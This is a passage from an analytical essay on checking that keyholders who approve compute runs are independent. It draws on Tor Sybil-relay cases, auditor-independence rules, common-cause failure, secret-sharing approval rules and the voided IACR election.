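| Middle | 35% | 24.3% |
| Exit | 5% | 4.6% |
| Both ends of a random path (entry × exit) | 0.8% | 0.48% |

If KAX17 had declared itself as one family, the last row would be zero. The address rule would have made little difference, since only one pair in 50 would share a block if the relays were spread evenly over 50 blocks. For users whose guard belonged to KAX17, the danger was greater than the last row shows. With a 5% exit share, the group would more likely than not have controlled both ends of at least one of such a user's first 14 paths.

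Nusenu noticed the group in 2019 because many of its relays had no contact address and were similar in other ways. Some early relays did have an email address, which someone had also used on a Tor mailing list to argue against removing malicious relays. Gizmodo reports that the authorities removed many of the group's relays in October 2019, while The Record reports that its exits were removed in October 2020. A large group of exits with no contact details appeared immediately afterwards, but nusenu couldn't establish that the same operator ran them.

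In December 2020, Tor Project staff saw that dozens of relays had been joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappearing, and they wrongly guessed that this was a software bug. In September 2021 they found undeclared relays that seemed to have one operator and got the authorities to reject them, but similar ones kept arriving. A tip from an anonymous user at the end of October exposed the wider group, and the authorities removed several hundred relays on 8 November. Both the monthly spikes and the new arrivals then stopped. Gk blames poor monitoring tools, a lack of trust between volunteers, staff and authorities, and above all too few resources.

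Nobody has publicly identified the operator known as KAX17. Nusenu doubted that KAX17 was a research project, because researchers rarely run hundreds of relays for years, hide their contact details or replace relays that have been removed. Nusenu found no evidence that KAX17 had identified anyone, only that it could have.

Its large share of middle relays may be a clue to its purpose. An attacker can use middle relays to find the guard of an onion service, a server that hides its location behind Tor. Each visitor makes the service build a new path, so the attacker can connect repeatedly until one of its own relays is next to the guard. With 35% of middle positions, it would succeed within ten connections about 99% of the time. Tor has since made this harder by having onion services keep some of their middle relays for longer. In 2024 a German reporter claimed to have evidence that police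 had located the guards of onion services between 2019 and 2021. In *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services*, nusenu (2024) called the period familiar but would only say "maybe, maybe not" about a connection.

### Looking for relays that behave alike

*Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) describes a program, sybilhunter, that looks for patterns like KAX17's midnight arrivals. In a Sybil attack, one party takes part under many identities. Sybilhunter searched records from 2007 to early 2016 for relays that came and went together, had similar settings or kept changing their cryptographic identities. The paper describes 20 groups. The largest had 4,615 relays in Google's cloud in December 2014, and the authorities began rejecting them within hours.

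A smaller group of relays did more harm in 2014. It had more than 120 relays, which the study links to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They controlled both ends of some connections to onion services and passed signals from one end to the other. Most of the relays were in two address blocks, the minimum needed to control both ends under Tor's rule. The group stayed in the network for more than five months after growing to more than 120 relays.

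The study also tested how well sybilhunter could find the rest of a group from one member. It found every member in 66% of the searches on declared families, but in none of the searches on groups that had attacked users. The families were probably easier because honest operators often give all their relays the same settings. The program also missed six hostile groups that another tool caught by sending test traffic through exits and checking whether it came back altered. Test traffic would not reveal a group that only watches traffic and alters nothing, so the study calls its count a lower bound.

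### Parties that run no relays

Someone who runs no relays can also see both ends of a path. Traffic from the user to the guard, and from the exit to the website, crosses the networks of internet providers and the large carriers that connect them. If one carrier is on both routes, it can compare traffic patterns just as a hostile guard and exit would. Tor's rules for choosing relays don't take these routes into account.

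In *Users Get Routed* (2013), Johnson, Wacek and colleagues simulated how long users could avoid such exposure. A party running its own relays, with about as much bandwidth as some of the largest volunteer groups, had more than an 80% chance of controlling both ends of at least one of a user's connections within six months. It typically took 50 to 60 days to become the user's guard, but less than two and a half days to become one of the user's exits.

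To study the risk from carriers, Johnson and colleagues simulated users at five internet providers in Germany and Italy, estimated the routes their traffic would take and picked the network best placed to watch them. In the worst location, that network saw both ends of at least one connection for 46% of typical web users within a day, and for over 98% within three months. In the best location, the three-month figure was 44%. But even in the worst location, a median of only 1.6% of typical users' connections were exposed.

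Johnson and colleagues also studied exchange points, the facilities where networks hand traffic to each other. In the best location, the most dangerous exchange point exposed 3.7% of typical users within 30 days. When they grouped the exchange points by owner, the figure rose to 12.4%. As with mining pools, ignoring ownership understates the risk.

These results describe Tor in 2013, when clients had three guards and replaced them every month or two. The simulation also assumed that anyone who saw both ends of a path would always match them. Perry (2025), in *Relaxing Path Restrictions in Arti*, a proposal for Tor's newer client software, argues that internet providers match the ends less accurately than relays do, because a provider sees several of a user's paths mixed together in one connection.

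*Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) measures which networks Tor depends on, without simulating users. It combines records of internet routes with the list of relays and their bandwidth from 2015 to 2025, and gives each network a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the share of Tor's traffic crossing it. It leaves out the highest and lowest readings so that a network near an observation point does not look more important than it is. No network has scored above 0.08 on the entry side since 2023. On the exit side, the Dutch research and education network SURF rose from almost nothing to 0.59 in 2024.

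The rise came from a well-meaning operator, Hart voor Internetvrijheid, a Dutch group that promotes internet freedom. It went from fewer than 20 exit relays to more than 300, all in one network that connects to the internet through SURF. A path has only one exit, so neither the family rule nor the address rule limits how much exit traffic one operator or carrier can handle.

The figure of 0.59 probably overstates SURF's share, since Wang and Cho's chart shows the Dutch group providing at most about a fifth of exit bandwidth. Their formula gives more weight to hosting networks with more internet addresses. Tor clients ignore address counts when they choose relays, so this weighting may explain much of the gap. The 2024 score also covers only 1 January. Wang and Cho call the scores estimates of concentration, not of any user's exposure.

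Countries can be more dangerous than carriers because a state can order several networks to cooperate, sometimes in secret. A state can watch the entry traffic of users inside the country through their internet providers, so g is effectively 100% for them. If networks it controlled also carried 20% of exit traffic, it could see both ends of one in five of these users' paths, and keeping the same guard would not help.

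Smaller countries may also depend on foreign carriers. In Wang and Cho's figures for Malaysia, the Hong Kong company PCCW Global scored 0.907 on the entry side in August 2025. A month later its score had halved, after relays at a few hosting companies shut down or lost capacity.

### Why not avoid risky networks?

A client could refuse any path that crosses the same network or country twice, but the relays it never uses can reveal where it is. A user in Germany who avoided German networks would have a different pattern of relays from a user in Brazil. Johnson and colleagues note that Tor ignores the client's location because taking it into account might make users less safe.

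Perry points out that even the existing rules leak information in this way. Suppose the operator of a user's guard also runs relays that handle 5% of exit traffic. The family rule keeps the client from using those exits with that guard. If the user logs in to a website over 100 paths and none of them exits through that family, the chance of this happening by luck is 0.6%, so the website can guess who runs the guard. If the client switches to a second guard in order to use those exits, the user's internet provider can see the switch and guess the exit's family.

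Perry proposes applying the family and address rules only between the middle relay and the exit, so that a family could supply both ends of a path but never the whole path. He argues that the rules bind only honest operators, and that no known attack by relays has relied on correlation without first finding the guard or using some other signal. But honest operators can lose control of their relays. Under his proposal, a hacker or a court that gained access to a large, honest family could watch both ends of some paths, which the current rule prevents. The proposal was still open when Perry wrote it, and the Tor Project notes in its path rules that it is reconsidering the trade-off.

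Avoidance also shifts traffic onto fewer relays. If every client avoided networks that carry 20% of exit traffic, the remaining exits would carry 25% more. A hostile group with 5% of exit traffic would end up with 6.25%, because clients had stopped using the honest relays in the risky networks.

Wang and Cho suggest changing where new relays go instead. Their method finds the carrier with the highest score and adds a relay in whichever network would lower that score most, then repeats until the budget runs out. Clients everywhere would still choose relays by the same rules, so the method would not reveal anything about a user's location. They have not yet tested it, and it would need volunteers to rent from hosts they might not otherwise choose. The choice of hosts for exit relays is already narrow because many hosting companies refuse them over the complaints they attract.

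## How can anyone check that keyholders are independent?

The Tor Project can remove relays once it learns that one party runs them, but it can't show that the thousands left are unconnected. Google dropped its first definition of independent log operators in 2015 for much the same reason. To prove that two keyholders are unconnected, an inspector would have to rule out every possible relation between them. No pair would pass, because any two people share something, even if it's only a currency or a search engine.

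An inspector can still certify the narrower claim that a complete record doesn't contain a particular tie. If payroll tax records cover everyone and no employer appears twice, no two keyholders have the same declared employer. The value of such a result depends on how likely the search was to find the tie if it existed. Suppose one pair of keyholders in five has a secret common funder. If a search of bank records would expose four out of five such pairs, a pair that passes has about a 5% chance of being tied. If the inspector only asks for a signed statement, and a quarter of the tied pairs would admit the tie, a pair that passes has about a 16% chance of being tied.

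### Where regulators draw the line

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so regulators have had to decide which other ties to prohibit. *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance" and lists ties that disqualify them. In a note to the rule, the SEC acknowledges that it could not consider every circumstance. *Fees charged to audit clients*, guidance from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, gives a 15% fee threshold for public-interest clients, such as listed companies.

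Company law has its own tests for who controls a company. In Britain, one company counts as another's parent if it holds most of the votes or can appoint most of the board. Companies must also register their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them.

| Tie | Threshold | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor owns shares in the client | One share, for people involved in the audit, their spouses and dependants | Up to 5% in the hands of the firm's other partners |
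| Auditor joins the client | A year's wait before taking a senior finance post | A job promised for the year after |
| Auditor's family works for the client | Close relatives in accounting posts | Friends, cousins and old colleagues |
| Client's fees | 15% of the audit firm's income | 14%, or a partner whose career rests on one client |
| Control of a company (Britain) | Over half the votes, or the right to appoint most directors | A lender or main customer who could ruin the company |
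| Beneficial ownership (Britain) | Over 25% of shares or votes, or significant influence | Four relatives with 25% each and an unwritten agreement |

The exact percentages are conventions. The SEC first proposed barring auditors from borrowing from anyone who held more than 5% of a client's shares, then adopted 10% because other securities rules already used that figure (SEC 2019). In 2019 it replaced the number with a test of significant influence, because the fixed limit also applied to brokers who held customers' shares in their own names.

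A bigger gap for keyholders is that these rules compare one auditor with one client. A foundation could provide 14% of the income of each of nine keyholders, and each would pass the fee test. An inspector therefore has to look for names that recur across the group.

Ties also tend to shift to where nobody is checking. In *It pays to have friends*, 87% of the company boards studied were independent by the usual tests of money and family, but only 62% were when social ties to the chief executive were also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and linked their dismissal more closely to poor results. Friendship may not be the cause of these differences, because companies with weak oversight may be more likely to choose friends as directors.

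Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated*, followed companies after a regulatory change made their boards more independent. Chief executives became more connected to their fellow executives, through appointments and existing social ties, except where they had gained social ties with directors instead. This suggests that one kind of tie can replace the other. Kim, in *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, reports a similar substitution on audit committees, which oversee companies' accounts. After US law tightened in 2002, some committees replaced members who had formal links to the company with friends of the chief executive, and those companies adjusted their reported profits more than others did. A rule against keyholders sharing an employer could likewise lead someone trying to capture them to rely on shared friends.

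### Assuming a tie until shown otherwise

Nuclear engineers look for traits that parts share instead of trying to prove that two pumps are independent. According to the NRC, they group parts with the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment and treat each group as likely to fail together. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) calls these shared traits coupling factors. One example is a wrong setting in a calibration procedure that technicians follow for several valves. Another is contaminated fuel that disables every emergency generator on a site. For keyholders, coupling factors would include having the same signing device, training course, briefing or building.

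The method relies on what people can observe, so keyholders don't have to admit anything. It can also work after a problem has appeared. Most of the shared weaknesses in the NRC's records for 1980 to 1995 were found without an emergency, typically because a test revealed a fault in one part and the operators then checked the matching part. If a keyholder turns out to have a compromised device or a secret employer, the sensible next step is to check everyone who shares that trait.

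Coupling factors show where a tie may exist but not how strong it is, and guesses about its strength tend to be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, where the regulator demands "sufficient independence" between safety barriers. It estimated that the share of failures due to common causes ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, while a widely used industry handbook put it at 5% to 7%.

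Estimates like these require many failures. For emergency diesel generators alone, the NRC had 131 common-cause events and 1,346 independent failures, and no group of keyholders will ever have such a record. The checklist also assumes that nobody is hiding relevant facts, such as who made a pump, but a captured keyholder has every reason to hide who is paying them.

### What PwC's partners left out

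The best evidence on sworn statements of independence comes from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In January 1999, the SEC ordered an outside review of the firm as part of a settlement over breaches of the independence rules, according to CNNfn's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000). That March, PwC told its professional staff to report every violation. Of its 2,698 partners, 1,301 reported at least one, according to The CFO's *The SEC should start listening* (2000).

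*Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) describes how the investigators then checked whether partners had reported all their violations. The investigators picked 200 partners at random and demanded three years of their tax returns, along with investment and loan statements. Lawyers blacked out the names, and PwC auditors compared each holding with the firm's client lists. Of the 200 partners, 155 (77.5%) had at least one unreported violation. Allowing for sampling error, the figure for all partners was probably between 72% and 82%. When the outside lawyers rechecked 30 files, they found four violations that PwC's auditors had missed.

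Most of the omissions seem to have been innocent. Partners forgot holdings, misread the rules or did not consult the lists, though at least one person admitted breaking the rules deliberately. A letter in *Critical of Special Report* (Journal of Accountancy, 2000) quotes the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, as calling the vast majority of the infractions minor and inadvertent. *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the investigators did not try to find out whether the violations had influenced any audit, and that they came across no evidence of it. The study is strong evidence that declarations are incomplete, but it doesn't show that partners with undeclared shares judged their clients differently.

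PwC is so large that its partners had thousands of forbidden investments to track, and a keyholder would have fewer things to forget. PwC's more junior staff did much better than its partners, with unreported violations in 8.5% of cases. Even at that rate, a group of nine would have a 55% chance of at least one incomplete declaration. A captured keyholder, unlike a forgetful one, would also choose carefully what to leave out.

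### What twenty votes can show

Keyholders' decisions are weak evidence of whether they have hidden ties. Two people who always vote together may simply have read the same accurate report. If every request in a year is plainly safe, nine captured keyholders will approve them all, just as nine honest ones would.

Even where requests are contested, there are too few of them. Suppose two keyholders each approve about half the requests and have agreed on 80% of them so far, which is a correlation of 0.6. The table gives the range of true values that fit this record at 95% confidence.

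| Votes so far | Agreed | True rate of agreement | True correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 0.13 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 0.42 to 0.75 |

After ten votes, the pair could be unrelated or nearly identical. After twenty, chance alone is unlikely to explain their correlation, but it could still be weak or almost total. Pooling all 36 pairs among nine keyholders narrows the range. If their average correlation over twenty votes were 0.2, the true average would lie roughly between 0.04 and 0.36, so the group could be equivalent to anywhere from about two to about seven independent judges. Pooling also hides the connection if only one pair secretly shares an employer, because that pair is averaged with 35 others.

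Keyholders will probably approve far more than half of the requests they see, which makes their votes even weaker evidence of whether they are independent. If each approves 95% of requests, two independent keyholders have a 37% chance of agreeing on all of the first ten, and two whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 have a 61% chance. An inspector who sees ten agreements out of ten therefore learns very little about which kind of pair it is.

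Whoever has captured the keyholders can also wait. An employer, for example, may let its staff vote as they like until the one run it cares about. Even if outsiders could recognise every ordered vote, finding none in ten votes would be compatible with orders in up to 26% of cases, and finding none in twenty with up to 14%. Getting that limit below 1% would take 299 votes.

Written reasons are more useful than votes for checking independence. If keyholders submit their reasons under seal before any discussion, two who give the same wrong figure very likely relied on the same source, because there are many ways to get a figure wrong honestly. Organisers could also collect more data by giving keyholders old or invented cases whose right answers are known. Agreement on 400 out of 500 such cases would put the correlation between about 0.5 and 0.7. However, this test measures shared error and would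 miss capture, because a captured keyholder would answer practice cases honestly.

### Drills and unannounced visits

Inspectors can also submit a request that the rules forbid, such as one missing a safety test, and see who approves it, who refuses and who reports it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, did something similar in 2007. Its investigators invented a company and, within 28 days, got it an NRC licence to buy radioactive materials. They tried again in Maryland under another invented name, but withdrew when state officials said they would inspect the premises.

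Such drills expose careless approvers, but there is less reason to think that they make anyone more careful. In a trial on about 19,500 staff of a hospital system in San Diego, published in 2025, people who received training through fake phishing emails had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than people who did not. Drills are also a poor test of capture, because an approver risks nothing by refusing a stranger's forged request but may lose their job by refusing an employer. Nor can any organiser decently simulate a threat to someone's family.

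Drills also give capturers a new excuse, because they could tell keyholders that a real request is only a test. Organisers should never ask anyone to sign a request because it is only a test. A drill request should name a run that the hardware could not start anyway, so that approving it does no harm.

An unannounced visit can test whether keyholders still control their keys. The inspector asks the keyholder to sign a readable sentence containing the date and a phrase chosen on the spot. A string of random digits would be dangerous because it could encode a real request. If inspectors visit all nine keyholders at the same moment, nobody can be carrying five people's devices. A correct signature proves that the key works and is in the room, but it doesn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

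Ties change after the first inspection, so keyholders need a duty to report new jobs, funders and permissions. Some will not comply. WoSign and StartCom, for example, did not report that they had come under one owner. Scheduled rechecks limit how long an unreported tie can last. The Ronin thief used a permission that had been out of date for about three months, so monthly reviews would have given at least two chances to find it.

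Someone also has to check that the inspectors are independent. AICPA's *Report on the Independence Quality Control Systems of the Four Reviewed Firms* (2002) describes a review of the independence controls at the four largest US accounting firms, including automatic tracking of partners' investments. The four firms paid for the review, and the consultants included seven retired partners of three of those firms. No consultant sat on the main team reviewing their former firm, but some specialists helped assess firms they had once worked for. Donald Kirk, who oversaw the process, had left one of the firms almost 30 years earlier and had no financial ties to any of them.

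People who understand a field well enough to inspect it have usually worked in it, so some overlap between inspectors and the people they inspect may be unavoidable. Inspectors' legal powers seem to matter at least as much as their distance from those people. The PwC investigators learned the truth because they could demand tax returns, and an outsider without that power would have had only the partners' declarations.

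### A list of criteria

In the table, "verified" means that records or a physical test would probably expose a false claim, and "sworn" means that the keyholder's word is the main evidence. The 5% income limit is as arbitrary as the auditors' figures, but it is stricter than 15% because one funder may pay several keyholders.

| Status | Criterion | Evidence | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | No employer, with its subsidiaries, has two keyholders | Payroll tax records, company registers | A consulting contract through a shell company |
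| Verified | No source provides over 5% of two keyholders' income | Household tax returns and bank statements for three years | Payment to a friend, or after the term ends |
| Verified | No state's law reaches enough keyholders to approve a run | Passports, residence permits, location of keys | An undeclared second citizenship |
| Verified | Each keyholder has a working key to hand | Unannounced, simultaneous signing tests | A borrowed key, returned before the visit |
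| Verified | Devices have different makers, chips and software | Purchase records, taking sample devices apart | One supplier behind two brands |
| Sworn | No shared debts, close friendships or family ties | Declarations, civil records, interviews with colleagues | Leaving one out |
| Sworn | Nobody has promised a later job or payment | Declarations, a ban on such jobs for some years | A spoken promise |
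| Sworn | Nobody else directs the keyholder's votes | Declarations, drills, sealed reasons | Good behaviour until the vote that matters |
| Cannot be known | No copy of the key exists | Devices built never to release a key make copying harder | A copy made at the factory |
| Cannot be known | No state has served a secret order | None that a keyholder could lawfully give | A denial under threat of prison |
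| Cannot be known | No shared belief will mislead the whole group | Practice cases give a rough measure | Nobody needs to |

If a keyholder can't or won't supply the evidence, it is safer to assume that the tie exists and count the group's protection on that basis. The same assumption helps to decide whom to investigate first. In the invented group, Funder F has four of the five keyholders it needs, so one secret grantee among the others would give it the fifth. An inspector with time to search only five keyholders' bank records should start with K1, K2, K3, K4 and K9, who declared a different funder.

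## Can the approval rule itself allow for shared ties?

When an inspector finds that several keyholders share a tie, the organisers can replace some of them or keep everyone and change which combinations of approvals are enough. In the invented group, country P's law reaches six of the nine keyholders, so P can supply five approvals alone. If the rule required five approvals with at least one from K7, K8 or K9, P would need an approval from a keyholder its law does not reach.

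A plain threshold is the simplest kind of approval rule. With nine keyholders, there are only nine plain thresholds, from 1-of-9 to 9-of-9, but about 3 × 10⁴¹ rules in which an extra approval never turns a permitted run into a forbidden one, a number first computed in 2023.

### Rules that no threshold can express

Giving some keyholders more votes than others cannot produce every approval rule either. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, prove this with four people, A, B, C and D. A and B can approve together, as can C and D, but no other pair can. Whichever of A and B has more votes must have at least half the required total, or the pair would fall short. The same goes for C and D. Those two could then approve together, which the rule forbids.

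No weighting produces the rule about country P either. P's six keyholders must not be enough on their own, while four of them and one outsider must be enough, so an outsider has to count for more than two insiders. But then three outsiders and one insider would also be enough, even though four people are too few.

If the data centre's hardware checks nine separate signatures, a programmer can write the rule into the check. This is harder when keyholders hold pieces of one key, because the dealer must then split the key in a way that enforces the rule.

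### Splitting a key under any rule

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 that a dealer can do this for any such rule. Their method works like the padlocks in Shamir's puzzle. There is one lock for each group that must not be able to approve but could if any other keyholder joined, and everyone who is not in the group gets a key to that lock. The rule about country P would take 112 locks, one for P's six keyholders and 111 for the groups of four that include someone from outside P. K1 to K6 would each carry 65 keys, and K7 to K9 would each carry 56.

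Benaloh and Leichter found a method that usually needs far fewer pieces. The dealer writes the rule as a formula built from "and", "or" and thresholds, then passes the key down through it. At an "or", the dealer gives both sides the same number. At an "and", the dealer splits the number into random parts that add up to it, and at a threshold, splits it with Shamir's curves.

Suppose a run needs approval from two of a company's three reviewers and from either of two government inspectors. The key is 7, and all sums use remainders after division by 11, so 18 counts as 7.

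1. The dealer picks 10 at random as the company's part. The government's part must then be 8, because 10 + 8 = 18.
2. The dealer draws a line that starts at 10 and climbs by a random slope, here 5. It passes through 15, 20 and 25, which count as 4, 9 and 3, and each reviewer gets one of these.
3. Both inspectors get the number 8.

To recover the key, the reviewers with 4 and 9 see that the line rises by 5 at each step. One step back from 4 is −1, which is 10 modulo 11. An inspector adds the government's part, 8, to get 18, so the key is 7 modulo 11. Three reviewers without an inspector can find the 10, but the government's part could be anything from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different key. Two inspectors with one reviewer cannot recover the key either, since one of Shamir's points alone reveals nothing about the reviewers' part.

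In what cryptographers call a compartmented scheme, each group must contribute approvals, and extra approvals from one group cannot replace another's. Gustavus Simmons, who worked at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, described such schemes in the late 1980s. Their intended uses included actions that two states control jointly under a treaty.

The rule about country P combines a compartment with an overall threshold. Under Benaloh and Leichter's method, the dealer splits the key into two parts, shares one so that any five of the nine keyholders can recover it, and gives a copy of the other to each of K7, K8 and K9. That takes 12 pieces, compared with 558 padlock keys. Ernest Brickell showed in 1989 that rules of this type need only one piece per keyholder, no larger than the key.

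### Listing who may fall together

Even when any approval rule can be enforced, someone still has to choose one. With a threshold rule, the designer assumes that an opponent can corrupt at most a certain number of parties, such as four. In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer instead listed the sets of parties that one opponent might corrupt together. They were studying secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result, such as the total of their salaries, without revealing their own figures.

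Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer restate the 1997 results in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*. If the opponent only reads what the corrupted parties know, the parties can compute any function securely exactly when no two sets on the list together contain everyone. If the opponent can also make the corrupted parties cheat, no three sets can together contain everyone. The two-set condition applies again if the parties can broadcast messages and accept a tiny chance of error.

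The condition about two sets has a short proof for keyholders. Suppose sets A and B together contain all nine keyholders. If everyone in B refuses, only members of A are left. If those members can approve a run, whoever captures A can start a bad one, and if they can't, whoever captures B can block a good one, so no rule prevents both.

If no two sets on the list together include every keyholder, it always works to permit a run whenever all those who refuse belong to a single set on the list. A captured set cannot block a run that everyone else approves, because all the refusers belong to that set. It also cannot approve a run by itself, because everyone else would be refusing and would have to belong to one other set, and the two sets would then include every keyholder.

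The six capturers in the invented group are firm X (K1 to K3), firm Y (K4 and K5), funder F (K5 to K8) and the countries P (K1 to K6), Q (K7 and K8) and R (K9). No two of them together cover all nine keyholders. Even P and F miss K9, so there must be a rule that resists each of the six acting alone.

One such rule leaves out K5 and K6, whom both P and F can reach, and sorts the others into three blocs. The first is K1 to K4, and three of the four must approve. The second is K7 and K8, who must both approve, and the third is K9. A run needs the approval of two blocs. Since each of the six capturers reaches only one bloc, none can approve or block a run alone. No plain threshold does this, because it would have to be at least seven to stop P from approving a run and at most three to stop P from blocking one.

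Under the bloc rule, K5 and K6 lose their votes although nobody suspects them, and K7, K8 and K9 can approve a run by themselves. The rule also fails against some pairs of capturers, such as P and F.

Fitzi and colleagues refined the list by separating the parties an opponent controls from those whose information it can only read. Keyholders need a similar distinction, because a thief with copied keys can approve but can't block. Designers can keep one list of sets that might wrongly approve and another of sets that might block. A suitable rule exists as long as no set from the first list combines with one from the second to include every keyholder.

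### Servers need more separate groups

Computer scientists have applied the same idea to groups of servers that store copies of one record. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) point out that an attacker may be able to capture several servers at once if they belong to one organisation or run the same software. They therefore list the sets of servers that may fail together, and prove that the record can stay correct and available only if no four of those sets together cover all the servers.

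The number is four because each set can cause a different problem. A user who updates the record can't wait for every server, so one set may miss the update. A second set may not answer someone who reads the record later. Among the servers that both users reached, a third set may give false answers. The remaining honest servers must not all fit inside any listed set, or the reader couldn't tell their answers from false ones. If the record carries a signature that servers can't forge, a dishonest server can only withhold the latest version, and the limit drops to three.

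This matters if the nine keyholders also store the official record of approved runs on their own servers. Countries P, Q and R are enough for an approval rule, since no two of them include all nine keyholders. But the three together do include all nine, so the record would not be safe against the failure of one country, even with signatures. The record would need servers in at least four countries, or five without signatures.

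### What each rule costs in blocked runs

A group of keyholders can block a run exactly when the remaining ones can't approve it. If a designer removes a combination from the approving list, the keyholders outside that combination can therefore block a run. Requiring an approval from outside P removes seven combinations, namely all six of P's keyholders and the six ways of choosing five of them. K7, K8 and K9 can then block a run by themselves, whereas blocking one previously took five refusals.

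The table compares five rules for the same nine people. The two middle columns assume that each country has a 10% chance of capturing its keyholders in a year, independently of the other countries, and that it can then make them approve or refuse. The last column assumes that each keyholder is independently unreachable one day in ten.

| Approval rule | Fewest refusals that block | Wrongful approval by captured countries | Blocking by captured countries | Days blocked by absence |
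|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | 5 | 10% | 10% | 0.09% |
| Five, with one from outside P | 3 | 1.9% | 10.9% | 0.18% |
| Any seven | 3 | 1.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Five, with one from each country | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10.9% |
| Two of the three blocs | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

Raising the threshold to seven protects against captured countries exactly as well as requiring an outsider. But it blocks runs on about 30 times as many days, because any of the 84 trios can then stop a run by being absent, while only one trio can under the outsider rule. If the designers are sure that country P is the problem, a rule aimed at P blocks far fewer runs.

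Requiring approval from every country makes wrongful approval very unlikely, but K9, or anyone who captures K9, can then block every run alone. The rule is also less safe than it looks, because balancing countries does not balance funders. Funder F pays K5 and K6 in country P and K7 and K8 in country Q, so F and K9 together have five approvals from all three countries.

The bloc rule is the only one in the table that reduces both risks from captured countries, because P can still block under every other rule. However, it loses more days to absence than the outsider rule.

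### The election that nobody could count

Keyholders can also block by accident. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for three directors and four officers. Its voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key. All three had to help decrypt the result, so that no two could conspire to read the votes. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his key, and the association had to annul the election. Yung has published research on sharing keys, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the loss.

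heise online's *WTF* observes that the association seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. It repeated the election from 21 November to 20 December, NDTV reports, and this time two of the three keys were enough. DIGIT adds that the trustees got clearer written procedures and that Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced Yung.

If each trustee has, for example, a 2% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule 0.12%. But the 2-of-3 rule lets two trustees collude, which the 3-of-3 rule was meant to prevent. A commenter on Schneier's blog proposed 3-of-5 instead, which would still stop any two trustees from colluding and would survive the loss of two keys. But it would need two more trustees with no ties to the others.

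Losing a key is a worse form of blocking than refusing to use it, because a keyholder who refuses may still be persuaded. A keyholder can also pass off a deliberate loss as an accident. Nothing suggests that Yung's loss was anything but an honest mistake, but a trustee who disliked the likely winners could have voided the election in the same way and given the same explanation. The IACR was able to hold its vote again within a month. Keyholders could similarly replace a lost key if enough of them remained to authorise the replacement, which is impossible under a rule that requires everyone's approval.

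### Delays and penalties

The delay that Crowell & Moring recommended after the Drift theft gives deceived keyholders time to realise their mistake. Suppose thieves have deceived five keyholders, each of whom has an even chance of noticing during the delay and withdrawing approval. If they notice independently, all five stay deceived about 3% of the time. If they rely on the same tampered web page, all five may stay deceived half the time, so a shared tool weakens the delay as well as the threshold. A delay also does little against a government or an employer that keeps up its pressure until the delay ends.

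If any keyholder can cancel a run, one captured keyholder can block every run. If keyholders can withdraw only their own approvals, a captured one can still approve and then withdraw on the last day. The organisers could guard against this by collecting a few more approvals than they need.

Ethereum takes part of the deposit of any validator that signs contradictory votes. About 18 days later it adds a second penalty, which depends on how many others broke the same rule within about 18 days before or after that validator's offence. The second penalty, as a fraction of each offender's deposit, is three times the offenders' share of all deposits. If that share is 0.1%, each offender loses an extra 0.3% of its deposit. If it is a quarter, each loses 75%, and at a third or more, each loses everything.

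This works without the designer having to list any ties. An operator who uses the same software or hosting company as a quarter of the network risks a far larger loss than one whose set-up is rare, and operators know their own set-ups better than an inspector would. In 2024 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed similar penalties for validators that go offline together.

The method would be hard to transfer to keyholders. Two contradictory signatures prove a validator's offence, whereas people can argue for years about whether a training run should have gone ahead. Keyholders who were all misled by the same report would face the largest fines, which would give them a reason to keep quiet about the mistake. A state that ordered nine approvals could also pay the fines itself.

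### Ties that are not on the list

A rule designed around ties also shows everyone which ties its designers worry about. Malkhi and Reiter noticed this problem with servers, since a published list of the failures a system can survive also shows attackers which ones it can't. They devised a version that hides the list from users but needs slightly more servers, ten instead of nine to survive two failures. Keyholders can hardly hide their rule, and if it requires someone from outside P, then P knows exactly which three people to approach.

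A tie that the designers have missed does more damage. Suppose funder F also pays K9 in secret. F then reaches five keyholders, K5 to K9, in all three countries. It can approve a run alone under the plain 5-of-9 rule, the outsider rule and the rule requiring every country. It can also do so under the bloc rule, because K7, K8 and K9 make up two of the three blocs. Of the five rules in the table, only 7-of-9 still stops F. That rule blocks more runs than the outsider rule does, but it doesn't depend on knowing who is tied to whom.

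Even if the designers discovered the payments, they could not write a better rule. P reaches K1 to K6 and F reaches K5 to K9, so together they now reach all nine keyholders, and any rule that prevents either from approving a run alone must let each of them block one alone. To prevent both unilateral approval and unilateral blocking, the organisers would have to replace K9 or another keyholder.

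## Does vetting keyholders make them less independent?

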